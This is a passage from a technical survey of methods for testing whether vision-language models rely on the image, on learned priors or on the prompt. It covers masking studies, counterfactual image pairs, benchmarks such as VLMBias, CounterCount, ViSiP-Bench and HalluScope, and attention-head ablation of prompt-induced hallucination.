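At temperature 0, the model would answer "yes" whether the odds were 96 to 1 or 9 to 1. A tester who looks only at the answer would call the model insensitive, even though covering the object had removed most of its preference for "yes".

### Effects on free-form descriptions

Lan and colleagues also asked models to describe AMBER's images. When three-quarters of each image was blacked out, the descriptions covered 27–43% of the listed objects, compared with 38–65% for the original images. The average share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 5–8% to 9–12%. Mixing the image heavily with random noise, which the study calls "blur", affected coverage less.

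Lan and colleagues consider these changes small for such severe damage. However, backgrounds such as sky and floor can extend into the visible quarter. AMBER's lists also describe the undamaged pictures, so a correct guess about what is behind the black area counts as supported. The scores may therefore understate how much the models invented.

Entirely black pictures had a much larger effect, but the effect varied by model. Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned an absent object in 95.5% of its descriptions of black pictures, compared with 32.8% for the original pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B did so in 5.1%, and InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B never did. Lan and colleagues warn that some of the extreme values may come from the scoring method.

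Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, asked people and nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 (both 2025), to describe 200 pictures in one sentence each. They then covered a third of each picture at a time and measured how much the new description differed from the original. In one example, Gemini (2023) originally described a woman looking on as people flee a burning building. Its description left out the woman when one part of the picture was covered, and the fire when another part was covered.

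Murlidaran and Eckstein counted an error when a model relied on clearly different regions of the image than people did. The newer models made almost none of the study's other errors, such as missing or inventing objects, but still sometimes made this one. The measure is rough because it compares only three numbers per picture and uses text-embedding similarity, which also changes with wording. The prompt asked for a "best guess", which allowed the models to fill in what they could not see.

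### Why an answer may stay the same

An unchanged answer has at least six possible explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: other parts show the same thing | Cover those parts too | The answer changes once all of them are gone |
| Scene context: the setting suggests the object | Replace the object, then also change the setting | The claim survives the first change but not the second |
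| A visible silhouette | Cover an area of equal size whose shape reveals nothing | The answer changes when the outline disappears |
| Failed region detection | Have people check or draw the regions | The answer changes when the right region is covered |
| A correct "no" | Score present and absent objects separately | The unchanged answers are mostly about absent objects |
| A prior | Use an unrelated photograph | The model gives the same answer without the scene |

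Lan and colleagues' results best support scene context as the explanation. The preference for "yes" after the replacement was well above its level with no image, which a prior alone would not explain. An unrelated photograph would test the prior better than a black picture does. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a graded version of the test, in which many answers stayed the same through seven levels of increasing blur.

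Detection is most likely to fail when the evidence is not an ordinary object. Zhang's detector found no box for about 19% of the HallusionBench questions, mostly ones about charts. On questions where people had marked the evidence, *VAUQ* (2026) found that covering the marked region predicted wrong answers better than blanking the whole image. Its automatic method for choosing the region did about as well.

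Even with all these controls, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the region when it was visible. A model may recognize a bat from its pixels when it is visible and infer it from the batter's stance when it is covered. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models' reliance on images is shallow, but their masking results also fit a model that falls back on the scene only when it can't see the object. The replacement results are harder to explain this way, because the picture shows something else in the bat's place.

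### Pictures unlike any in training

The main objection to this method is that a photograph with a black rectangle is unlike most of the model's training data, so the answer may change because the picture is strange rather than because information is missing. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that image classifiers based their predictions on the pattern of the mask, and named this problem "missingness bias". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, shows a picture of a flatworm that is classified as a "crossword puzzle" after scattered squares are removed.

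VLMs can also treat the mask as part of the scene. Chaturvedi and colleagues blacked out a panda with a laptop in an advertisement that also showed a boy on a sofa. The model described the black rectangle as a television and the boy as watching it.

The models in the classifier studies differ from VLMs, and some of the older results come from convolutional networks. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, cite evidence that vision transformers, the type of network most VLMs use as encoders, tolerate masks much better. But Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumor in a scan, then changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant areas are blacked out, although the tumor is still visible.

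Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without random masks. They reduce it with a small correction to the model's output scores. The correction needs a fixed set of answers, so it suits yes-or-no questions better than descriptions. A tester who can see only the model's text output can still use their measurement. If "yes" becomes less common when the masks cover only irrelevant areas, the masking itself is pushing the model toward "no".

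Every filling has a drawback. According to Balasubramanian and Feizi, blur looks more natural than a black patch but leaves information behind, so a model that can still read the blurred region will look insensitive to the region. Generated background looks more natural than blur, but the image generator may draw the missing object again. In Zhang's test, blurring and covering gave almost the same share of insensitive answers, which suggests that leftover detail in the blur was not the main cause. A tester should try at least two fillings and trust an effect more if it appears with each.

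The objection that blurring or masking makes the picture look strange is strongest when the answer changes, because strangeness alone could explain the change. The equal-sized control helps because it makes the picture about as strange without hiding the evidence. If the answer stays the same, the strangeness wasn't enough to change it, though it may have led the model to rely more on the scene. Realistic edits that change the correct answer mostly avoid this problem, because the picture still looks ordinary and there is a new correct answer for the model to give.

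## Editing the image so that the right answer changes

A counterfactual pair consists of two nearly identical images with different correct answers to the same prompt. For example, the tester takes a photograph of a dog, edits a copy to add a fifth leg, and asks "How many legs does this dog have?" about both versions. The correct answer is four for the original and five for the copy.

The second version of the VQA dataset (2017), a large collection of questions about photographs, uses the same idea without editing any images. It pairs many questions with two similar photographs that have different answers, so a system that ignores the photographs gets at most one of the two right. Images A and B in the cup example are also a counterfactual pair, as are the photographs in which Lan and colleagues replaced an object. In most of the benchmarks below, the picture also contradicts a strong prior.

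### Making and scoring pairs

1. Choose a subject and a detail whose usual value is widely known, such as a dog's four legs.
2. Photograph or generate an ordinary picture of the subject.
3. Edit only that detail, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background.
4. Ask people who don't know the intended answers about both pictures, and drop the pair if they disagree with either answer.
5. Run the same prompt on each picture several times, in new conversations.
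6. Count the pair as correct only if both answers are correct.

The fourth step matters because image generators have priors too. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* that when they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Editing can also leave visible traces, so it helps to include a few pictures whose edits don't affect the answer, such as a different patch of grass.

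The last step gives

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers correct / all pairs.

A model that always gives the usual answer gets half of the pictures right but never both pictures in a pair. Guessing among four options gets 25% of the pictures right, but both pictures in only about 6% of the pairs. The same reasoning applies to the FLIP result from Dassen and colleagues.

With free-form descriptions, the tester checks the sentence about the edited detail. A description of the five-legged dog may give the new number of legs, give the old number or not mention legs. Most of the published results below come from short answers, where the model has to give a value.

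Pairs are also useful for studying a model's internals. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* uses them to find where visual evidence begins to influence the answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* found that replacing image states with ones containing counterfactual content moved answers toward that content.

### VLMBias

VLMBias, a benchmark by Vo and colleagues, contains pictures of familiar subjects with one change, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The questions are neutral, and most have a numerical answer. The main test covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. All five models answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered pictures. The table shows their average results on the altered pictures.

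| Altered picture | Correct answer | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car or shoe logo with a changed element | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flag with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess or xiangqi board with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game board with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |

Over the whole benchmark, accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched the usual one, which is about 91% of the errors. These totals include two other tasks that fit less well. In one, half of the pictures were unaltered optical illusions. In the other, the models counted shapes in one odd cell of an invented grid, where the "usual" answer came from the neighboring cells, not from training. On the five subjects in the table, accuracy was 9%, and 96% of the errors matched the usual answer.

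Random variation doesn't explain these results, because average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point when Vo and colleagues ran the test five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 (2025) did better, with an overall accuracy of 30.7%. It answered 85% of the questions about altered chess and xiangqi pieces correctly, but only 5% of those about animal legs.

People with limited viewing time scored between about 45% and 96% on VLMBias, so some of the pictures may simply be hard to count.

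### CounterCount

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer human baseline. It uses 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and keeps most of the counts small. For each picture, 25 people looked for a few seconds and chose among four answers. The majority answer was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones. A majority is more reliable than one person, but these results still show that the edits are easy to see.

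The 16 models, tested with reasoning turned off, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. Pair accuracy is therefore between about 41% and 49.5%. On the edited pictures, 77% of the wrong answers were the usual count, compared with about a third if the models had picked wrong options at random. The results were similar when the models completed a sentence instead of choosing an option, with accuracy falling from 90.9% to 46.8%.

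Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on edited ones. Two open-weight models from 2026, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the edited pictures, scoring 64.6% and 62.1% respectively. Accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a model counts what is in the picture.

Accuracy on edited pictures also varied widely by subject, at 20% for bugs and 82% for housing. It was 69% when the correct count was two, but only 20% when the count was seven or more, so counting difficulty matters as well as the prior.

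### Was it the prior or a miscount?

A model may give the usual count because it miscounted. If it overlooks a dog's fifth leg, it will answer "four" without relying on prior knowledge that dogs have four legs. All of VLMBias's altered animals have an extra leg, so miscounting could explain why models very often give the usual answer for them.

Removing a part makes a better test than adding one, because a model that reports four legs on a three-legged dog has counted one that isn't visible. In CounterCount, the models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the removals and 22% to 36% of the additions. Overlooking parts can't explain the higher rate for removals. A fourth leg could be hidden behind the others, which would make "four" a reasonable guess, but people seldom made that mistake.

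Two further experiments suggest the correct count is available inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision (2024). The classifier distinguished five-legged from four-legged animals 95% of the time. The full model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "four".

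Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the image tokens at the last layer of three small models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025), Qwen3.5-4B (2026) and Gemma-4-E2B (2026). They trained it only on ordinary photographs. When it redrew VLMBias's altered animals, people counted the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the results, even though the models almost never gave that number. A trained classifier or generator may extract information that the model can't easily use, so this result doesn't rule out every failure of perception. But it makes it unlikely that the encoder lost the extra leg.

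The prior also explains only part of the problem. LLaVA-OneVision told five plain rectangles from four only 66% of the time, although rectangles have no usual number. Vo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from their pictures to make the subjects less familiar. For the five main models, the share of usual answers fell by 41 points, but accuracy rose by only 21. The remaining 20 or so points went to different wrong answers, so weakening the prior exposed errors that it had masked.

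Alzahrani and colleagues found smaller effects on their easier pictures. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that recognizing the subject in the picture is enough to trigger the prior. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered and telling them to count only what they saw also added 4.3 points. Turning on reasoning added 3.8 points for the four open-weight models they tried.

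### Checking knowledge and perception first

In *VLind-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to rule out other explanations before they test the prior. One of their edited pictures shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword instead of a torch. The model judges a pair of statements at each of four steps.

| Step | What the model receives | What it must judge correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ordinary picture | By common sense, the statue holds a torch and not a sword |
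| Perception | Edited picture | The statue is present and an umbrella is not |
| Willingness to contradict common sense | Edited picture and a sentence saying that the statue holds a sword | According to the sentence, the statue holds a sword and not a torch |
| Prior | Edited picture only | According to the picture, the statue holds a sword and not a torch |

The model passes a step only if it judges both statements correctly, so it cannot pass by always answering "true". The last step is scored only on cases where the model passed the other three. The third step is useful because some models tend to reject any answer that contradicts common sense, even when the text states it. If a model gives the correct answer about the sword when the text mentions it but not when the picture shows it, the problem is specific to the picture.

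These checks can change how models compare. LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B, both from 2023, each passed the last step in 21% of all cases. Among the cases where each model had passed the earlier steps, LLaVA scored 42% and InstructBLIP 15%. Much of LLaVA's apparent reliance on priors was therefore failure at the earlier steps. GPT-4o (2024) scored 90% on the same measure.

However, the perception step covers only whether the statue is there, not what it is holding, so a model that fails the last step may have mistaken the sword for a torch. To check for this, a tester can add a question about a close-up that shows only the edited detail. The prompt in the last step also includes an instruction to forget common sense, so Lee and colleagues' scores may be higher than they would be with an ordinary request for a description.

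### Measuring each model's own prior

VLMBias and VLind-Bench rely on the assumption that all models would give the same answer without the picture. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing is Believing* that models agreed on this answer less than 80% of the time. In their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, they therefore ask each model every question first without the picture and then with it, and check whether the answer changes.

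The 4,500 pictures show scenes that are unusual but possible. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and the question asks what he wrote. Each question has four options. If b is the model's answer without the picture, v its answer with the picture, and a the correct answer, then

Prior Adherence Rate = (questions where b ≠ a and v = b) / (questions where b ≠ a).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions without pictures and gets 10 right. Those 10 are left out because the model's prior agrees with the picture. If it keeps its wrong answer on 27 of the other 90 after seeing the pictures, its rate is 30%. The accuracy figures below use the same filter.

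| Model | Prior Adherence Rate | Accuracy with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview (2025) | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 42.7% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5 gave some other wrong answer only 4% of the time, so about 87% of its errors repeated the answer it gave without the picture. This is strong evidence that the text and the prior shaped those errors. But a model may also repeat that answer when a detail is hard to see, so the rate doesn't show that the prior always overrode clear visual evidence.

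The method also requires the model to answer without the image, and some models don't. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-5.5 usually returned nothing when the image was missing. A tester should report how many questions are excluded for this reason, since the rate can't include them.

For open-weight models, Ma and colleagues also measure how far the picture moves the model toward the correct answer. This measure, Visual Information Gain, is the log-odds of that answer with the picture minus its log-odds without it. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 10.6, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 40,000, yet it kept its original wrong answer 43% of the time.

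Larger models generally resisted their priors better in Ma and colleagues' overall results, although the paper concludes that they are no better at it. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the adherence rate fell from 63% for the 3B model to 37% for the 72B model. It fell with size in the other families too, apart from a tiny rise between the two largest InternVL3 models. CounterCount also found that larger open-weight models were less biased, except in the Gemma-3 family. In VLMBias, however, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the usual answer more often than the 7B model (68% against 53%). Size seems to help on most of these tests, but not reliably enough to predict how a particular model will do.

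### Do examples in the prompt help?

If a model can count legs but relies on its prior instead, a few examples might be enough to make it count. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested this with questions about counts, colors, shapes, directions and positions. Before each question, they showed the model up to 32 other pictures with correct answers. The examples covered the answers evenly and, where possible, included as many edited pictures as ordinary ones.

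With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) rose by 27.2 points on edited pictures but only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B rose by 15.1 points on edited pictures and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have improved about equally on both kinds of picture. Across five model families at around 30 billion parameters, gains in overall accuracy ranged from 9.7 points (Qwen3-VL) to 30.3 points (Qwen3.5).

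Wang and colleagues conclude that the models already had the visual ability and that the examples helped them use it. A second experiment fits this explanation. Blocking the image tokens that most strongly represented the familiar subject, such as "peacock", raised Qwen3-VL-32B's counting accuracy by 14.2 points without any examples. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less.

But the examples also showed the models that unusual pictures were common, which could make an unusual answer more likely even if the models looked no more closely. On counting, Qwen3-VL-32B gained 32.6 points on edited pictures and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, so some of the effect may be a new expectation replacing the old one. A tester who uses examples should therefore include ordinary pictures in the test.

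Examples helped less when counting itself was hard. On pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior was involved, they raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others. The smaller Qwen3-VL models also gained little, and shuffling the answers in their examples made little difference.

VLMBias shows that the benefit also depends on the model. With two examples, GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 10% to 25%, while o4-mini's rose from 0.2% to 1.8%. Some of o4-mini's responses contained doubts about whether the examples were labeled correctly. When Vo and colleagues strengthened the labels and added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1's accuracy reached 61%. The same changes cut the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number of legs from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy was only 8% because most of its answers were now wrong in other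 ways.

### When the image has too much influence

Some prompts ask about something other than what the picture shows. If a picture shows a watermelon with a red rind and the user asks what color the rind usually is, the answer should be "green". A model that answers "red" is too sensitive to the image for that question.

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li and colleagues tested whether models can both follow an image and ignore it when told to. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 counterfactual pictures about settings, colors, counts, sizes and weights. Each model receives the same picture and question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. The score compares the probabilities the model gives to the image's answer and the usual answer. An item counts as correct only if the model prefers the right answer under both instructions, so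 a model that always or never follows the picture scores zero.

Six small models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families averaged 14.7%. Choosing at random would give 25%, so the models tended to prefer the same answer whatever the instruction. They still preferred the picture's answer 31% of the time when told to ignore the picture, and the usual answer 54% of the time when told to use it. Overall, they more often failed by relying too little on the picture, although they leaned toward it on questions about color and size.

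The models could ignore a sentence about as often as a picture showing the same fact. But when told to follow the sentence, they did so 74% of the time, compared with 46% for the picture. This comparison favors text, because a sentence states the fact directly, while a model has to work it out from a picture.

Li and colleagues then tried two ways to improve control. Extra training on questions about settings raised the average score across all five types to 52.7%. The other method, steering, changes the model's internal state while it runs and leaves its weights alone. If h is the vector at the last token position in a chosen layer, and u is a learned direction of length 1, steering replaces h with

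h − (u · h)u + cu.

Steering removes whatever h contained along the learned direction u and replaces it with a fixed amount c. One value of c pushes the model toward the picture and another toward its prior. With no instruction in the prompt, steering along u raised the score from 14.7% to 37.7%, while steering along a random direction lowered it to 5.9%, so u specifically affects how much the model relies on the picture or its prior. But the tester still has to choose the right value of c for each question, so steering doesn't teach the model to recognize which source the user wants.

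A picture can also influence an answer without making it false. In *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) showed seven models photographs of cats, dogs and food, and asked for adjectives that describe the breed or type of food. The models included GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (2026). Some photographs were close views of the subject, and others showed it in a wider scene, such as a dog playing or a dish on a busy table. The study used only photographs in which every model had recognized the breed or food correctly. Since the prompt asked about the breed or food in general, the type of photograph shouldn't have mattered.

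To compare the two sets of answers, Wang and colleagues used the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|,

where P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of each term w with close views and with wider scenes. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no terms in common. They then shuffled the photographs between the two groups 5,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce. The difference was statistically significant for 41.4% of the combinations of model and breed and 71.4% of the combinations of model and food, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Close views generally led to more words about an animal's appearance and fewer about its temperament.

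The higher figure for food doesn't show that food descriptions are less stable. The study used 30 photographs of each food per group but only eight of each breed, which makes small differences easier to detect for food. A statistically significant change may also be too small for a reader to notice.

How much a model's answer should change with the image depends on the request. When the prompts asked about the photograph itself, the difference was significant for 29 of 30 breeds with Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) and all 30 with GPT-4o-mini, as it should be for photographs with different content. For a question about a breed in general, Wang and colleagues suggest having the model name the breed first, then asking about that breed in a separate prompt without the photograph. This works only if the model names the breed correctly.

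## Changing the prompt while the image stays the same

To find out how far a description follows the prompt, the tester keeps the image fixed and changes only what the prompt says or implies about it. The prompts can be arranged in a series of steps, each testing a different kind of influence. The examples here use a picture of two white cups beside a teapot, with no spoon.

| Step | Example prompt | What it isolates |
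|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Describe this image" and, separately, "How many cups are there in the image?" | What the model reports from the picture and its priors |
| True hint | "I think there are two cups here. Describe the image." | How much correct text improves the description |
| False hint | "I think there are three cups here. Describe the image." | Whether the model corrects an open claim |
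| Presupposed object | "What is the spoon beside the teapot made of?" | Whether the model corrects something the question takes for granted |
| False count | "Describe the three cups in this image." | Whether a wrong detail about a real object enters the description |
| More detail | "Describe this image in as much detail as you can." | Whether a request to write more adds unsupported claims, without any false information |

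### Why the neutral question comes first

A model that miscounts the cups may write "three" whatever the prompt says. A tester who runs only the false-count prompt would blame the prompt for a mistake the model makes anyway. The tester can avoid this by asking the neutral question in a separate conversation and keeping only the pictures that the model gets right.

One correct answer is a weak filter. Suppose the correct answer is "two", and the model answers "two" 60% of the time and "three" 40% of the time. The picture will usually pass a single check, but the model may later write "three" without any influence from the prompt. If the tester asks ten times and requires at least nine correct answers, this picture passes only about 5% of the time. The filter also favors easy pictures, so the results apply only to pictures that the model can read.

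### True and false hints

A test needs true hints as well as false ones, because false ones alone can't distinguish a model that checks the prompt against the picture from one that rejects everything. Khayatan and colleagues report results on CP-Bench, a benchmark with 750 questions that presuppose something true about a picture and 750 that presuppose something false. They also trained models to reject false presuppositions. The last column adds the first two, so a model that ignored the picture and accepted the same share of both kinds of question would score 100 there.

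| Model | True presuppositions accepted | False presuppositions rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 100% | 0.5% | 100.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 88.0% | 19.2% | 107.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B after the extra training | 69.6% | 75.0% | 144.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 81.8% | 28.8% | 110.6 |

The original models barely distinguished true presuppositions from false ones. The training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score on false presuppositions by 56 points, but the model also began to reject many true ones, and its score on those fell by 18 points. A test that used only false presuppositions would have missed this loss.

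True text can also raise accuracy without making the model look at the picture more closely. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* gave 11 VLMs hard questions about pictures, each accompanied by easier questions about the same picture and their correct answers. The most helpful kind of easier question raised average accuracy by 8 to 18.5 percentage points, depending on the type of hard question. The study concludes that the easier questions and answers supplied visual grounding the models had lacked. But the answers also put facts about the picture into the prompt, so the models may have read those facts from the text. Giving the easier questions without their answers would separate the two explanations.

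*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested 11 VLMs with false hints that contradicted the picture. Performance fell by an average of more than 48.2% after one round of persuasive conversation. Persuasion combines a false claim with arguments for it, so a tester can separate their effects by also stating the claim once, without argument. To test the effect of tone, *Tone Matters* uses synthetic scenes that lack certain key details and varies the prompt over five levels, from neutral questions to abusive demands and rigid format rules. Even details that don't describe the picture can change the output, as Vohra's patient descriptions did when scans were missing.

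### When a hint may settle the reading

Some pictures have more than one correct description. The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit, with the duck's bill serving as the rabbit's ears. If the prompt is "Describe the rabbit," a description of a rabbit is correct, and the hint only affects which of the two correct readings the model gives. A prompt about a horse would be a false hint.

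This suggests a test with four combinations of image and prompt. For the drawing, the model should accept "Describe the duck" and "Describe the rabbit" but reject "Describe the horse." For an ordinary photograph of a duck, it should reject "Describe the rabbit." A model that accepts all four prompts is following the prompt, while one that rejects the rabbit in the drawing is keeping its first interpretation of the image.

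In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) tested 12 older models, including LLaVA-1.5, on 29 ambiguous figures. Most models were strongly biased toward one reading of each figure. None of the sample descriptions of the duck-rabbit mentions a rabbit. For a more precise measure, Panagopoulou and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to two labels, such as "duck" and "rabbit", given the picture. Changing the brightness, tint or resolution made little difference to most models, but rotating the picture had a larger effect.

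Replacing the labels with synonyms had a much larger effect. The average probability of the duck reading rose from 61% to 81%, and the probability of the face reading rose from 26% to 94% for a figure that can be seen as a grimacing face or a beggar. Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that language priors strongly influence how the models interpret the figures. However, the method scores each label as text, so a common word can score higher than a rare one whatever the picture shows. Scoring the same labels with a blank picture would show how much of the change comes from the words alone. The researchers also report that rewording the prompt had a significant effect, but the averages across models moved by less than 7 points for every figure, possibly because individual models moved in opposite directions.

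The same applies to ambiguous photographs, such as the one with a half-hidden shape behind the teapot. Before counting a hinted claim as an error, the tester can ask people who haven't seen the hint whether the claim fits the picture.

### Presupposed objects

The HalluScope benchmark tests presupposed objects on two sets of 3,000 images. The object names in one set come from human labels, and those in the other come from a detection model. To find an absent object that would be plausible in a scene, a program scores each candidate c by how strongly it is associated with the objects s that are present:

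score(c) = Σ max(PMI(c, s), 0), where PMI(c, s) = log [P(c, s) / (P(c) P(s))].

P(c, s) is the share of images that contain both objects, and P(c) and P(s) are the shares that contain c and s, respectively. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is positive when two objects appear together more often than they would by chance. A baseball cap scores highly for a scene with a bat and a belt.

In most cases, the models were over 85% accurate on objects that were present and on unrelated absent ones. Compared with the average of those two figures, accuracy was 8 to 38 points lower for plausible absent objects and 36 to 87 points lower when the question presupposed them. Khayatan and colleagues state that every model exceeded 85% on both sets, but in their own results Molmo-7B-D (2024) correctly rejected only 76.5% of the unrelated objects in the set based on the detection model. It recognized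 about 98% of the present objects, so it seems to have a general tendency to answer "yes", which may partly explain its other errors.

Each image comes with all the question types, so the averages reported earlier also give a minimum for how often a presupposition changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on plausible absent objects fell from 85.3% to 58.0% when the question presupposed them, so on at least 27% of the images it answered the neutral question correctly but accepted the presupposition. That is about a third of the images where it answered the neutral question correctly. The minimum is 20% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 90% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These shares are better evidence of prompt-driven errors than the raw averages because they leave out images where the model also got the neutral question wrong.

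Two details of the method may have raised some scores. GPT-5 mini judged whether each response accepted the object, but it was given only the response and the object's name, not the question, and was instructed to count the object as absent if the response didn't mention it. If a model answered "What color is the chair?" with just "Red", the judge could therefore count this as rejecting the chair. The second detail is that Qwen2-VL-7B helped decide which objects were absent when the detection software was unsure, so the labels may share some of its mistakes. That could be why it did better than the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plausible absent objects.

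### False counts

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tested the false-count prompt on LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024), Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) and Janus-Pro-7B (2025). They first asked each model "How many [objects] are there in the image?" for the 491 images in CountBench, and kept only the images that the model counted correctly. They then asked the model to "Describe the N+k [objects] in the image", where N is the true number and k runs from 1 to 5.

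The responses were free-form descriptions of up to 75 tokens. A program took the first number in each one, skipping negated phrases such as "there are not eight waterlilies". For pictures of two to four objects, the models repeated the false count in about 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. For pictures of more than four, the rate approached 80–90%, and the size of the error made little difference. In one case, a model described a picture of nine cats as showing 59. LLaVA-OneVision repeated such extreme counts less often than the other two models, but it too usually repeated them when the picture had many objects.

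Rudman and colleagues suggest that models follow the prompt more when they are less sure of the count. Under the neutral question, the models gave most of the probability to the correct number when there were up to four objects, but gave more of it to neighboring numbers when there were five or more. Across individual pictures, the correlation between these probabilities and following the prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

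The filter may explain part of the difference between small and large counts. Accuracy on the neutral question was 85–91% for two to four objects but only 48–56% for seven, so the pictures of seven objects that passed probably include more that were answered correctly by chance. However, difficulty telling nine cats from ten would not explain an answer of 59.

#### Colors

The same models also received prompts with a false color, such as "Describe the purple banana" for a picture of a yellow one. This task required no counting, but the models still repeated the false color in 80% (Qwen2-VL), 85% (Janus-Pro) and 99% (LLaVA-OneVision) of their responses. The banana example avoids a problem in HalluScope, where the prior and the prompt favor the same wrong answer. Bananas are usually yellow, so the prior agrees with the picture, and "purple" can only come from the prompt.

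But the color result may overstate how often the models were wrong about the picture. Most of LLaVA-OneVision's responses copied the phrase from the prompt, as in "The purple banana", and a model can repeat the user's description of an object without checking it against the image. A false count is easier to interpret when the model also describes each extra object.

#### Removing a few attention heads

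An attention head is part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens. Rudman and colleagues disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output at every token with its average over all the tokens, which removes what the head contributes about any particular word. They ranked the heads by how often disabling them changed a false count to the true one, then disabled the top three in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models. The table gives results for false-count prompts, averaged over all five values of k.

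| Model | False count repeated, before | False count repeated, after | True count given, before | True count given, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on the neutral question changed by about one point for Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and rose by four for LLaVA-OneVision. The models could therefore still count, and the disabled heads had been helping to copy the number from the prompt. Disabling the same heads also reduced the share of responses with a false color to 5% for LLaVA-OneVision, 20% for Qwen2-VL and 45% for Janus-Pro. Since the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on counting, the color results are good evidence that the heads copy more than numbers.

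The correction was incomplete. The share of responses that gave neither the false count nor the true one rose from 5–12% to 19–26%, so some responses that had copied the false count now gave another wrong number or none. The choice of heads also matters. When Rudman and colleagues disabled ten heads in Qwen2-VL instead of three, the success rate fell from 67% to 3%.

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same underlying language model, Qwen2, with different vision encoders. The same two heads were the most influential in both, and the models shared five of their top ten. This suggests that much of the copying comes from the language model and existed before it was connected to a vision encoder. All three models have about 7 billion parameters, and Rudman and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

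### Is it obedience or misperception?

Someone could object that a model that describes three cups on request has followed the instruction and has not misperceived anything. People also go along with small mistakes in a question when correcting them seems rude or pointless.

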